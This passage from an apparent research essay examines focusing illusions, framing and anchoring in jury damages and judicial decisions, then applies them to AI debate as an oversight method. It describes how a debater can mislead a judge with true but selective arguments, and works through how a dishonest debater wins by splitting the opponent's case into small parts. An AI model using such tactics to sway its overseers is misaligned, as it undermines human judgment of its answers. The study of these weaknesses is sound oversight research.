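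Their last application is to framing. In an experiment by Rachlinski, law students advised either a plaintiff or a defendant on whether to settle for $200,000 or go to trial, with an even chance of a $400,000 award or nothing. Settling was recommended by 77% of those advising the plaintiff and 31% of those advising the defendant. On the salience account, the chance of getting nothing stands out to a plaintiff who could accept $200,000, and the chance of paying nothing stands out to a defendant who would otherwise pay $200,000. The usual explanation, from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, is that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. On either explanation, a debater could make moving to the coast look more attractive by describing another grey winter as a certain loss and the move as a chance to escape it.

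### Judging options side by side

The weights people apply can also depend on whether they see options together or one at a time. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) calls these joint and separate evaluation. In one experiment, students said how much they would pay two candidates for a programming job. Students who saw both would pay more to the one with more experience in the relevant computer language. But students who saw only the candidate with better grades would pay more than students who saw only the other. The students knew what a good grade was, but could not easily judge whether a candidate had a lot of programming experience without another candidate for comparison.

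Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, applied this to predictions of happiness. People usually choose in joint evaluation, then live with their choice in something closer to separate evaluation. The woman's judge compares two towns, but the woman would live in only one. Hsee and Zhang argue that differences that stand out in a comparison may hardly matter to someone who experiences only one option.

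In one study, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each of the other groups saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four figures | Happiness when seeing one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
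| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who saw all the figures expected to be much happier selling 240 copies than 80, but people who saw only one figure were about equally happy whether it was 80 or 240. Both groups agreed that selling nothing would be much worse than selling 80. Hsee and Zhang conclude that people exaggerate differences of degree, but not differences between something good and something bad.

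These ratings were all imaginary, and someone who sees only one figure may rate it 7 just because it seems good. A further study with 243 students in China used real experiences and included a task much like a debate judge's. Some students chose whether another person would write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Hsee and Zhang told the choosers to pick whichever would make that person happier, and the choosers knew the person would never hear about the alternative. Almost two-thirds picked the failure and the large chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who received that combination without choosing it rated their experience −0.71 on average, while those who got the success and the small chocolate rated theirs 2.41.

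The choosers had correctly predicted that writing about a success would be more pleasant. But they also expected the large chocolate to give much more pleasure than the small one, and it gave no more. They made this mistake even though they were trying to help and had all the relevant facts.

The replication evidence is incomplete. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments and reproduced the poem-book result, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed. Hsee and Zhang themselves found an exception. When they described the book by a professor's grade instead of its sales, joint and separate ratings were almost identical, because students already know how they feel about a B. Similarly, a judge who has lived in both sunny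 and grey places may be hard to mislead about how much sunshine matters.

Somebody with distinction bias misjudges how much pleasure something will bring, whereas students in the California study mainly misjudged how much good weather adds to satisfaction with life. A debate judge could make both errors by exaggerating how much more the woman would enjoy 300 sunny days than 250, and then giving that enjoyment too much weight. By Hsee and Zhang's rule, the judge should be less likely to exaggerate the difference between company and loneliness, because that is a difference between good and bad.

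Debate seems likely to encourage joint evaluation, since two sides argue for two answers in front of the same judge. A lone adviser who describes only the coast might leave the judge closer to separate evaluation. Hsee and Zhang treat the two as ends of a continuum, though, and expect a buyer who views a single house to compare it with their current home. Hiding one option would not reliably help, because seeing the alternatives together can correct one mistake while causing another. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces above a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. *Less Is Better* (2023) replicated that work mostly successfully.

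### Whether to list or to bundle

The focusing model implies that a debater with ten small advantages to present should combine them into one rather than describe them individually. Kőszegi and Szeidl prove that, in a choice between two options, merging two of an option's advantages into one of the same total size makes the option more attractive. The same reasoning implies that a debater should split up the other side's advantages, as the debater for the coast would do by treating each missed lunch as a separate and trivial loss.

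Research on probability suggests the opposite. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Breaking H into specific cases usually raises its total support, and so raises its judged probability, while breaking up the alternative lowers it. Suppose that a judge finds equal support for "she will regret moving" and "she will not," say 2 for each, and so puts the chance of regret at 50%. A debater then lists three ways in which she might come to regret it: loneliness, illness far from her family, and running out of money. If their supports are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the total rises to 3 and the judged chance of regret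 to 60%, although the debater has added no evidence.

The theory applies directly to a claim like this one, because loneliness, illness and money are different ways for the same prediction to come true. Tversky and Koehler's evidence applies only by analogy to the ten benefits of staying, because these can all occur together and the judge has to add up their value, not estimate the chance that at least one will happen. Even for probabilities, the formula has exceptions. It implies that the judged chances of two complementary answers add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

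In *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2021) tested how people's choices change when a benefit is concentrated and when it is listed in parts. Participants could do extra typing tasks for a more valuable restaurant voucher. They first decided, separately for each of eight workdays, how many extra tasks they would do that day to add about €3 to the voucher. They then decided how many they would do a day on all eight days to raise the voucher by the whole amount, from €7.50 to €31.30. Their earlier answers implied about 38 extra tasks a day, but they accepted about 76. Including the compulsory tasks, they were willing to do 22.4% more work than their earlier answers implied.

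For a second group, the experimenters wrote the value of the voucher as a sum, beginning €7.50 + €2.90 + €2.70, without giving the total. The voucher and the work were otherwise the same, but the excess fell from 22.4% to 7.5%. Listing the parts of a large benefit made it less attractive, as the focusing model would predict if people treated each part as a separate aspect. The remaining effect suggests that concentration in time also mattered.

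The main estimate depends partly on hypothetical answers, because about a quarter of participants accepted every offer and then stated their limit. Counting those people at the highest amount they had accepted still gives an excess of 19%. When participants in a control group repeated one of the single-day choices, they accepted slightly less work than before, so the excess was not just a result of making more choices. *Replication Report*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirmed the calculations but could not show whether new participants would behave the same way.

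A related experiment on money found the same pattern. People put less of a budget into a payment when it came in instalments, and the difference grew from 3.7 percentage points with two payment dates to 8.1 with eight. Writing a single day's payment as a sum of smaller amounts also lowered its share of the budget, by 2.6 points. These results count against a rival model, relative thinking, in which a wider range of values makes a given difference seem smaller. If that model were right, a debater who exaggerated the contrast in climate would reduce the weight a judge gives it.

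The voucher experiment does not settle whether a debater should list the benefits of living near family. Everyone could see every part of the voucher, so the list reminded nobody of anything. A judge who hears only that the woman should "stay near family" may not think of the spare key or the doctor, so a list could add value missing from the judge's estimate. For benefits the judge already has in mind, the list may only make each one look small. A test between these two accounts would need to vary both what people remembered and how finely the benefits were divided, and no experiment described here did both.

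In a debate, each side can describe the same benefits differently. Kőszegi and Szeidl imagine a seller who presents the laptop instalments as $1.28 a day while a friend points out that they come to $936. They expect the daily figure to make the instalments more attractive and the total to make them less attractive, but do not say what the buyer does after hearing both.

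## What courtroom advocacy shows about steering attention

Jurors in personal-injury trials regularly hear one side dwell on a harm and the other play it down. If they decide for the plaintiff, the injured person who is suing, they also have to decide how much money to award for pain, distress and other losses that can't be documented with receipts. These non-economic damages make up 50–80% of a jury's award on average, according to *Time Is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017). To set the amount, jurors have to judge how much worse a stranger's life has become, soon after a lawyer has spent hours or days directing their attention to the injury.

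### Why Sunstein expects juries to exaggerate

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the courtroom produces a focusing illusion. His paper *Illusory Losses* (2008) starts from findings that many serious injuries do surprisingly little lasting damage to people's happiness, which he attributes partly to adaptation but perhaps more to attention. A man who has lost two fingers, for example, spends most of his day thinking about other things, while the jury deciding his compensation may hear about his fingers all week. Sunstein expects the jurors to overestimate the harm, since people who mispredict their own feelings are likely to mispredict a stranger's too.

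Sunstein makes an exception for chronic pain, anxiety and depression. People with these conditions can't help attending to them, so a jury that concentrates on the condition sees something close to what they live with. Other people lose an ability without becoming less happy, and Sunstein thinks the law should still compensate them for the loss. For the remaining cases, he proposes civil damages guidelines to correct jurors' mistakes about happiness.

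The exception for chronic pain suggests that a judge could ask how much the woman in the northern town would herself think about each thing a debater describes. She might stop noticing the sunshine within weeks. But if her loneliness on the coast were anything like depression, she could not stop noticing it, and a judge would be right to dwell on it.

In *Willingness to Pay versus Welfare*, Sunstein suggests that juries are probably awarding greatly inflated sums for lost happiness. His argument, an inference from general research on how people forecast feelings, is stronger as a claim about what jurors believe than as a claim about what they award. A juror might think an injury has halved a man's happiness when it has reduced it by a tenth. The juror would be wrong about the man's welfare, but whether the award is too high also depends on how many dollars a tenth of his happiness is worth,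 and there is no agreed rate. The juror could exaggerate the loss and still award too little. Campbell and colleagues make a similar complaint about another critic, who called some awards artificially high without saying what the proper level would be.

### Disability and the enjoyment of life

Some American states let juries award money specifically for lost enjoyment of life, known as hedonic damages, and many others let juries count it as part of pain and suffering. In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) found that lawyers seeking this money for clients disabled by an injury present them as damaged people, and that courts uphold the awards on the view that disability necessarily limits enjoyment of life. Some judges have described a plaintiff as no longer a "whole person".

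In the studies that Bagenstos and Schlanger review, people without disabilities consistently rate life with a disability lower than people with disabilities rate their own lives. When disabled people do enjoy life less in the long run, Bagenstos and Schlanger attribute most of the difference to physical pain and to opportunities that society denies them. A lawyer who describes a client stuck at the bottom of a staircase makes jurors think about the client's legs, although the building's lack of a ramp is also part of the problem. Directing attention can therefore mislead people about the cause of a harm as well as its size.

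Bagenstos and Schlanger conclude that courts should stop awarding hedonic damages for disability. Unlike Sunstein, they don't want smaller awards overall. They would pay injured people in full for pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and anything else needed to take part in ordinary life. They think the total might well exceed what courts award now.

The main objection is that disabled people's contentment may be a form of resignation. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that an underdog may learn to bear a burden so well that he "overlooks the burden itself". They accept that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, but deny that this is enough reason to ignore those preferences. The jurors are mistaken if welfare is measured by life satisfaction, but they may be right if some abilities are good for people whether or not they miss them.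 Satisfaction surveys could not measure that kind of benefit.

Bagenstos and Schlanger also worry that awards based on tragedy make it harder for people to adjust to a disability. In *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, Huang (2008) asks whether lawyers act unethically when they keep reminding clients of their suffering to win more money. If Bagenstos and Schlanger are right, advocacy can change the welfare the court is trying to measure. Reading the debate about her own future could affect the woman's welfare in the same way.

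### Are the jurors really wrong?

Swedloff and Huang (2010), in *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness*, reply to both proposals. They think the supporters, whom they call "legal hedonists", have too much faith in adaptation. Huang had already made this point using a study that other scholars cited as evidence of substantial adaptation to disability. In that study, people regained about half of their lost happiness after a moderate disability, but only about 30% after a severe one.

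Swedloff and Huang also argue that damages compensate for more than lost happiness. Bagenstos and Schlanger quote a court that defined hedonic damages to include a person's inability to pursue talents and hobbies. An amateur cellist who loses the use of a hand can no longer play, even if she later becomes as cheerful as before. On this view, a jury is right to concentrate on the hand. Huang adds that patients with colostomies or on kidney dialysis often report being happy, yet say they would give up a lot of money or years of life to be rid of their condition.

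Their remaining objection is that the legal hedonists look only at how people feel once they have adapted, when even people who recover completely suffer first. This matters for the woman too, since a miserable first year on the coast would take up a larger share of the life she has left than of a thirty-year-old's.

These are good objections to cutting awards, but they are weaker against Sunstein's claim that a trial distorts jurors' attention, because a juror can exaggerate a loss that is real and lasting. Neither side settles how much a lawyer's choice of emphasis matters. The best evidence on that comes from mock-jury experiments in which people hear different versions of the same case.

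### Counting the minutes of pain

Some lawyers divide a plaintiff's suffering into days, hours or minutes and put a price on each. American courts disagree about whether to allow this "per diem" argument. According to Campbell and colleagues, 24 jurisdictions let lawyers request a total and break it down, while nine allow only the total. The Illinois Supreme Court objected that the arithmetic creates "an illusion of certainty".

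McAuliff and Bornstein tested the argument in 2010 on 180 Californians who were eligible for jury service. *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* (2013), a Plaintiff Magazine article for lawyers who represent injured people, describes the experiment. Participants read about an 18-year-old pedestrian who had been in severe pain for two years after a car hit her. The driver had admitted responsibility, so they only had to decide how much to award for the pain. Depending on the version they read, her lawyer asked for $175,000, $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month, or named no figure. The four requests come to about the same total.

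Participants awarded the most when the lawyer asked for $175,000 or $10 an hour, and less when the lawyer asked for $7,300 a month or no specific amount. In a follow-up, 73% thought the monthly rate would produce the largest total, and nobody chose the hourly rate. People seem to have looked at the dollar amount and ignored the unit of time, and a monthly sum larger than many people's pay may have seemed greedy.

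This is mainly evidence of anchoring, along with a reaction against figures that look excessive. If breaking up the time worked by making people attend more closely to the pain, the hourly request should have led to larger awards than the lump-sum request, but it didn't. However, the participants had nothing to think about except the pain, so the experiment left little room for a focusing illusion.

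Campbell and colleagues ran a more realistic version, in which 732 people watched a 40-minute video of a trial. A man accused his doctor of failing to order a scan that could have prevented a permanent disability. Participants decided whether the doctor had been negligent and, if so, how much to award. In some versions, the man's lawyer spent a few seconds calculating that the man would be in pain for 4,979,520 minutes, and in some, the lawyer asked for $5 million.

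| Lawyer's closing argument | Found the doctor negligent | Average award by those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and $5 million | 61.1% | $2.04 million |
| $5 million only | 50.8% | $1.89 million |
| Minutes only | 56.6% | $0.71 million |
| Neither | 51.1% | $0.47 million |

Asking for $5 million tripled or quadrupled the average award, a large anchoring effect. Counting the minutes had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The nine jurisdictions that allow lump-sum requests but forbid per diem arguments therefore permit the tactic that raised awards most in this experiment.

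But counting the minutes also affected the verdicts, even though how long the man would suffer has no bearing on whether his doctor should have ordered a scan. Of the people who heard the count, 59.0% found the doctor negligent, compared with 50.9% of those who didn't.

Campbell and colleagues say they can't explain this result, but they discuss two possible causes. Earlier studies found that jurors are more willing to hold a defendant responsible when the injury is severe, and the count may have made this injury seem worse. Alternatively, jurors may have liked hearing a reason for the request. In an experiment at a photocopier, 60% of people let a stranger go first when given no reason, compared with 93% when the stranger said "because I have to make copies". If the severity explanation is right, attention to the suffering influenced jurors' judgment of responsibility, which it should not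 have affected. That resembles a focusing illusion, but sympathy for the man would have the same effect.

The result is also fragile. The difference would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and it was one of several that Campbell and colleagues tested. When they repeated part of the experiment with 179 law students, the gap was in the same direction but too small to mean much on its own. Participants also rated the evidence of negligence on a six-point scale, and Campbell and colleagues detected no effect of the minutes on those ratings. The ratings may be closer than the verdicts to the probabilities that judges report in some debate experiments, such as Michael and colleagues' study.

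Observations of real juries suggest that jurors rarely adopt a lawyer's figure outright. Campbell and colleagues cite research by Diamond and others in which juries accepted 12.5% of requests that lawyers backed with specific evidence and 1.8% of requests without it. The lawyers who offered evidence may simply have had better cases.

### Separate lines on the verdict form

An experiment on verdict forms comes closer to the focusing illusion. Gregory and Winter (2011), whose results Plaintiff Magazine reports, had people read about a man whom a car accident had left with facial scars, chronic back pain, symptoms of trauma and a damaged hand that stopped him playing the piano. Everyone received the same instruction, which named four kinds of harm. People then gave either one figure for all the harm, two figures, or a separate figure for each kind. The average total was $169,990 with one figure,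 $277,573 with two and $405,483 with four.

Gregory and Winter traced the increase to the separate line for loss of enjoyment of life. The facts were identical, but people who had to put a figure on that loss separately awarded more overall. The focusing illusion predicts this result, although other explanations also fit. A man who can no longer play the piano is likely to be distressed about it, so some people may have compensated him once for the distress and again for the lost enjoyment. People may also feel that they should enter a substantial amount on every line of a form. It is also unclear whether the higher total was too high or the lower one too low, because people who gave a single figure may have overlooked the loss of the piano.

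Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues found the reverse with restaurant vouchers, where listing the parts of a benefit made it less attractive. The voucher's parts already had prices in euros, whereas the jurors had to value each harm themselves. The benefits of living near family have no prices either. If the juror result is the better guide to this case, the debater arguing for family should ask the judge to consider the lunches, the doctor and the spare key one at a time.

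Plaintiff Magazine tells its readers to get as many categories onto the verdict form as the judge will allow. If the judge refuses, it tells them to display a line for each category during closing argument. Lawyers, at least, expect to benefit from steering jurors' attention this way.

Lawyers also show juries graphic photographs of injuries and films of a plaintiff struggling through an ordinary day. Either could focus a juror's attention on the harm, but both also arouse pity and may provide real information, so a larger award would not be enough to show a focusing illusion. A better test would compare the usual film with an equally moving one that also included the parts of the day the injury did not affect.

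### How the defence can answer

Defence lawyers have to decide whether to respond to a request for damages. If they suggest a lower figure, jurors may take it as an admission that the defendant is responsible. Campbell and others tested this in an earlier mock-trial experiment, published in 2016, in which a plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence ignored the request, attacked it as outrageous, or said that any award should be no more than $50,000. Offering the lower figure did not make people more likely to find against the defendant. But none of the three responses effectively countered the $5 million request, and Campbell and colleagues later described high anchors as uniquely resistant to the usual tactics.

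ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a paper for defence lawyers, gives a more encouraging account of the same experiment. It reports that suggesting a lower figure reduced awards by 43% compared with ignoring the request, and by 76% compared with attacking it. These percentages presumably apply to the smaller request. By these figures, people awarded more than twice as much when the defence attacked the request as when it ignored it. Perhaps the attack reminded people of the requested amount without giving them an alternative. The paper also lists two older studies. A lower figure reduced awards in one and made no difference in the other.

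An anchoring effect and a focusing illusion may need different remedies, so these results are only weak evidence of what would happen in a debate. But they suggest that an opponent who merely complains about the weather speech could make the illusion worse.

### Do professional judges resist?

Professional judges have more training and experience than jurors, and no personal stake in the cases they decide. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, nevertheless found that framing affects them. Eight studies with over a thousand judges tested whether they treat a loss differently from a missed gain, using cases that included a salary dispute, a water right and a bankruptcy. The judges showed all four patterns that psychologists associate with loss aversion: their decisions depended on the starting point, they favoured existing arrangements, they gave extra weight to what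 people already owned, and they preferred a gamble to a certain loss.

This kind of framing would often help the debater who wants the woman to stay, because by moving she would lose her weekly lunches, whereas the sunshine would be a gain.

The unit in which judges state a decision can matter even more. Campbell and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Rachlinski and others asked judges to sentence the same offender. Judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while those who answered in months gave an average of 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. This result, along with the finding that magistrate judges awarded less after ruling on a meritless claim, makes it hard to believe that legal training protects people from the influence of irrelevant features of a question.

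None of these experiments directed a judge's attention to one part of somebody's life, so they are evidence about framing, scales and anchoring. Judges might still be better than jurors at keeping the rest of a plaintiff's life in mind, because they have seen many other plaintiffs.

### Judging one case at a time

Jurors usually see only one case, and lawyers aren't allowed to tell them what other juries have awarded. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that judging cases in isolation leads people to decisions they would reject if they saw those decisions side by side. Someone who judges a business fraud alone compares it with other frauds. If it is outrageous for a fraud, they want to punish it severely, without asking how bad fraud is compared with, say, physical injury.

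Sunstein and colleagues tested this with punitive damages. People ranked cases involving the same kind of harm consistently, but their judgments shifted when they compared a case with one involving a different kind of harm. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked people how much they would pay to protect public goods.

These experiments measured outrage and willingness to pay, not beliefs about welfare. Still, a debate judge could make a similar mistake. The sunny coast is outstanding compared with other climates, but good weather may not seem very important next to good hearing or a daughter who visits. The judge might never make that second comparison unless somebody suggests it.

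Hsee and Zhang's work on distinction bias suggests that comparing doesn't always help, but the two findings are compatible if the kind of comparison matters. Comparing two amounts of sunshine may mislead the judge, whereas comparing sunshine with company raises the question of how much each contributes to a life. Sunstein and colleagues also had a reason to trust people's judgments after comparing, because a legal system should treat different wrongs consistently. The woman will live only one of the two lives, so how it turns out matters more to her than consistency across cases.

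### Setting amounts and picking sides

A debate judge picks a side instead of setting an amount as a jury does, which removes much of what makes damages so easy to manipulate. *From Meaning to Money* describes turning an injury into money as an unusually ambiguous task for which jurors and judges get little guidance. Sunstein and colleagues found that people often agree about which of two similar cases is worse but disagree widely about the dollar amount. The strongest effect in these experiments, the anchoring effect of a $5 million request, depends on a dollar scale, which a debate about where to live doesn't have. A debater could still try to anchor a judge who has to report a probability, for instance by saying that the coast is 95% certain to suit her better.

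Exaggeration also matters less when the judge only has to choose. Suppose that living near her family is worth 6 to the woman and sunshine is worth 4. A judge who exaggerates both by half gets 9 and 6, and still reaches the right verdict. If the judge exaggerates only the sunshine by half, the values are tied at 6, and any further exaggeration of the sunshine produces the wrong verdict. In a damages trial, every exaggeration of the harm can add to the award, because the jury is setting an amount rather than choosing between two lives. Evidence that jurors overestimate injuries therefore doesn't establish that a debater could win with the weather speech. The debater would have to make the judge exaggerate one side's considerations more than the other's.

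The negligence verdicts in the trial video are closer to a debate, since participants had to choose a side. If the effect is real, a few seconds of argument changed the verdicts of about 8% of participants, even though their instructions made the man's suffering irrelevant to negligence. Someone judging welfare has no such instruction about sunshine, which does matter to some degree. It may be easier to give too much weight to a relevant consideration than to give any weight to an irrelevant one.

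However, a debater is freer to reply than a defence lawyer. According to ALFA International, the defence may leave damages until the end or not discuss them at all, because it worries how jurors will react to a lower figure. On the question of how much the plaintiff has suffered, such a trial is more like a consultancy than a debate. The debater arguing for family has no other issue to protect and plenty to talk about. In the 2016 experiment, the defence argued only about money. It never described the parts of the plaintiff's life that the injury had not affected, though that kind of reply is the most likely to work against the weather speech.

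## Whether an opposing debater can undo the effect

The debater arguing for family can answer the weather speech by telling the judge what it left out. If this reply usually works, the focusing illusion is a much smaller problem for debate than for advice from a single adviser. Supporters of debate have reasons to expect an honest reply to succeed, but the best ones concern lies, and the weather speech doesn't contain any lies.

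### The case for the truth advantage

A false answer needs supporting claims, some of which must also be false, and an opponent can keep challenging those until the judge can check one. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell illustrate this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with a game about a photograph of a dog. Two players can see the photograph, which is hidden from the judge, and one of them has to persuade the judge that it shows a cat. In their sample debate, the liar points to part of the dog's floppy ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replies that the cat's head should then be next to it, where there are only bricks. The liar says the cat is behind the bricks. The honest player answers that the picture would then have an edge where the bricks begin, and the liar resigns. If the game had continued, each player could have revealed one real pixel.

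In informal games, the honest player won most of the time. Irving and Askell were unsure whether this would carry over to AI, because people have trouble inventing details quickly and an AI might not.

The weather speech doesn't expose its speaker in this way. Only the impression that the weather will decide how her life goes is false, and no single fact can refute that impression the way a pixel can refute a false claim about the cat. The opponent therefore has to add facts rather than refute the speaker's, and hope that the judge weighs them sensibly.

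An opponent can also tell the judge about the bias. Irving and Askell count this as a legitimate move, and think debate could produce unbiased results if the judge is biased but willing to adjust. But they warn that debate may amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who readily accepts misleading evidence and resists corrections would teach the debaters to supply more misleading evidence. They suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it, though they call this only an intuition and add that the threshold may differ between questions. Someone able to judge an argument about passports might therefore be unable to judge one about sunshine.

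Irving and Askell's own trials showed that an honest debater can lose even without bias. Experts in theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a layperson, who misunderstood what was being asked and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The debater arguing for family has a similar problem. It can't see which parts of the woman's life the judge is picturing, so it may use a turn on the grandchildren when the judge had forgotten the doctor.

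*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* raises doubts about the truth advantage even where facts are checkable. In the study, panels of AI judges discussed each debate after reading it. When a panel consisted of three copies of the same model, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models with different personas. This is weak evidence about debaters, because the judges were discussing a debate that had already ended. Many also switched to conform, with those in the minority changing their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. The experimenters had instructed some judges to start from a false belief, and those judges may have kept their wrong answers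 because they were following the instruction.

### What competition between persuaders guarantees

Economists have studied a similar contest, in which interested parties supply facts to a decision-maker. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that the parties can withhold facts but can't lie. A shrewd decision-maker may then not need the parties to compete. A buyer who knows what the seller wants can assume the worst about anything the seller doesn't mention, which gives the seller a reason to mention it. The woman's judge could be equally suspicious of a consultant who talks only about the weather, but would need to know which other subjects should have come up.

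Competition doesn't generally help a less shrewd or less informed decision-maker. Milgrom and Roberts show that it can help if the parties' interests conflict sharply enough, because whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, one party gains by disclosing the fact that would prevent it. Debate builds in this conflict by design, since one side wins only if the other loses.

According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), competing persuaders may reveal less than they would if they colluded. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce what they reveal, whatever their goals, only if each of them can supply any further information alone, no matter what the others do. A limit on the length of a turn can break this condition, because a debater may have more to add than the limit allows.

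Both papers assume that decision-makers weigh the evidence correctly once they have it. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a naive decision-maker may fail to ask why a party mentioned one fact and not another, but still draws the right conclusion from a complete set of facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica's decision-maker follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. A judge with a focusing illusion does neither. In the numerical example based on Kőszegi and Szeidl's model, the judge knew about all eleven aspects of the woman's choice and still picked the coast. Competition can get the lunches, the doctor and the spare key mentioned, but these theorems don't imply that the judge will weigh them correctly.

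### How many turns the truth needs

An honest debater also needs time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question as a function of those features. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one feature. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying, reasoning that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. After 2*N* features, the judge runs out of patience and settles on the estimate that the revealed features support. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

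If the right answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal debaters will give it, because either of them could reveal every relevant feature alone. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey prove this by constructing questions that are especially hard to debate, some of which have counterparts in the woman's case.

Suppose the coast really is better for her, but the judge will accept this only after hearing that it has everything she needs, such as a doctor, a bus and someone to ring in an emergency. The debater for the coast has to establish every item, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A debater can also stall by raising a true but misleading problem, such as that the daughter's employer is closing its local office. The opponent then has to use a turn to explain that the daughter has already found another job nearby. On other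 questions, each new fact reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins.

Ordinary decisions may be easier. Kovařík and Carey also consider independent pieces of evidence, which they think is a reasonable approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge then adds up the evidence on each side, and each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest points. Applied to the woman's choice, their formula is

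log-odds that staying is better = *p*₀ + *E*ₛ(*N*) − *E*꜀(*N*)

where *p*₀ is the judge's starting view, *E*ₛ(*N*) is the combined strength of the best *N* arguments for staying, and *E*꜀(*N*) is the same for the coast. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, so zero means 50%.

In the earlier example, the coast had one advantage worth 3, and staying had ten worth 0.4 each. If these numbers measure the strength of evidence, and the judge starts at 50%, the verdict depends on how long the debate lasts.

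| Rounds | Evidence heard for staying | Evidence heard for the coast | Judge's probability that staying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 45% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3 | 73% |

This judge has no focusing illusion and gives every argument the weight it deserves. After three rounds, the judge is still badly wrong, because the debater for the coast has made its whole case and the debater for family has made less than a third of its own. A more suspicious judge might notice that the debater for the coast had run out of arguments, but Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge takes the revealed facts at face value and ignores how the debaters selected them.

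One suggested check on whether a debate is tracking the truth is to reverse the speaking order and see how much the outcome changes. This would not catch a focusing illusion, because the judge hears the same arguments and adds them up to the same total whoever goes first.

Short debates do much better on questions where a few considerations matter far more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey prove a version of this for questions where each consideration can matter at most half as much as the one before. The debater arguing for family has difficulty because the benefits of staying are all about the same size, so it has no short list of important ones.

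Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but expect that the failures they found in the worst cases might become normal with such a judge. They suggest that one way to model bias is to give the judge mistaken beliefs about the world before the debate starts. A focusing illusion would need a different model, because a judge can have accurate beliefs about the coast and still give the sunshine too much weight. Extra rounds would not fix that, because the judge would still weigh the considerations wrongly after the debaters had revealed all of them.

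### Who decides what counts as one aspect

The debater arguing for family might do better to say that moving would damage the woman's daily life, and treat that as one large loss, than to describe ten small benefits in turn. Kovařík and Carey think that debate will usually work better if debaters can make broad claims and leave the opponent to probe them.

In the focusing model, combining the small benefits into one is very effective. With weights equal to the gaps, as before, the ten separate benefits of staying lost by 1.6 to 9. Combined into a single gap of 4, they contribute 4 × 4 = 16, so staying wins by 16 to 9. The judge now reaches the right verdict, but believes that staying is better by 7 when it is really better by 1.

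A dishonest debater can use the same method. Suppose the coast is truly the better choice, by 3 to 2.5. The debater arguing for family again combines family's benefits into "daily life", which contributes 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. It then tells the judge that "climate" is really six things: sunshine, warmth, rain, ice, wind and the length of winter evenings. Each is worth 0.5, so together they contribute 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

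| True values | How the judge sees the aspects | Coast | Staying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying better, 4 to 3 | Climate whole, daily life in ten parts | 9 | 1.6 | Move (wrong) |
| Staying better, 4 to 3 | Both whole | 9 | 16 | Stay (right) |
| Coast better, 3 to 2.5 | Both whole | 9 | 6.25 | Move (right) |
| Coast better, 3 to 2.5 | Climate in six parts, daily life whole | 1.5 | 6.25 | Stay (wrong) |

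In this version of the model, an advantage with a total value of *A* contributes *A*²/*n* when the judge sees it as *n* equal parts. If each side keeps its own advantages whole, the side with the larger total wins, as it should. The verdict goes wrong when one side divides up its opponent's case more successfully than the other does. The arithmetic does not favour the honest side in that contest, so the reply helps whichever side controls the list of aspects.

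The result in the last row of the table holds even with a less extreme bias. The dishonest debater wins whenever 2.5 × *g*(2.5) is greater than 3 × *g*(0.5), which only requires the judge to give "daily life" a little over 20% more weight than each part of the climate.

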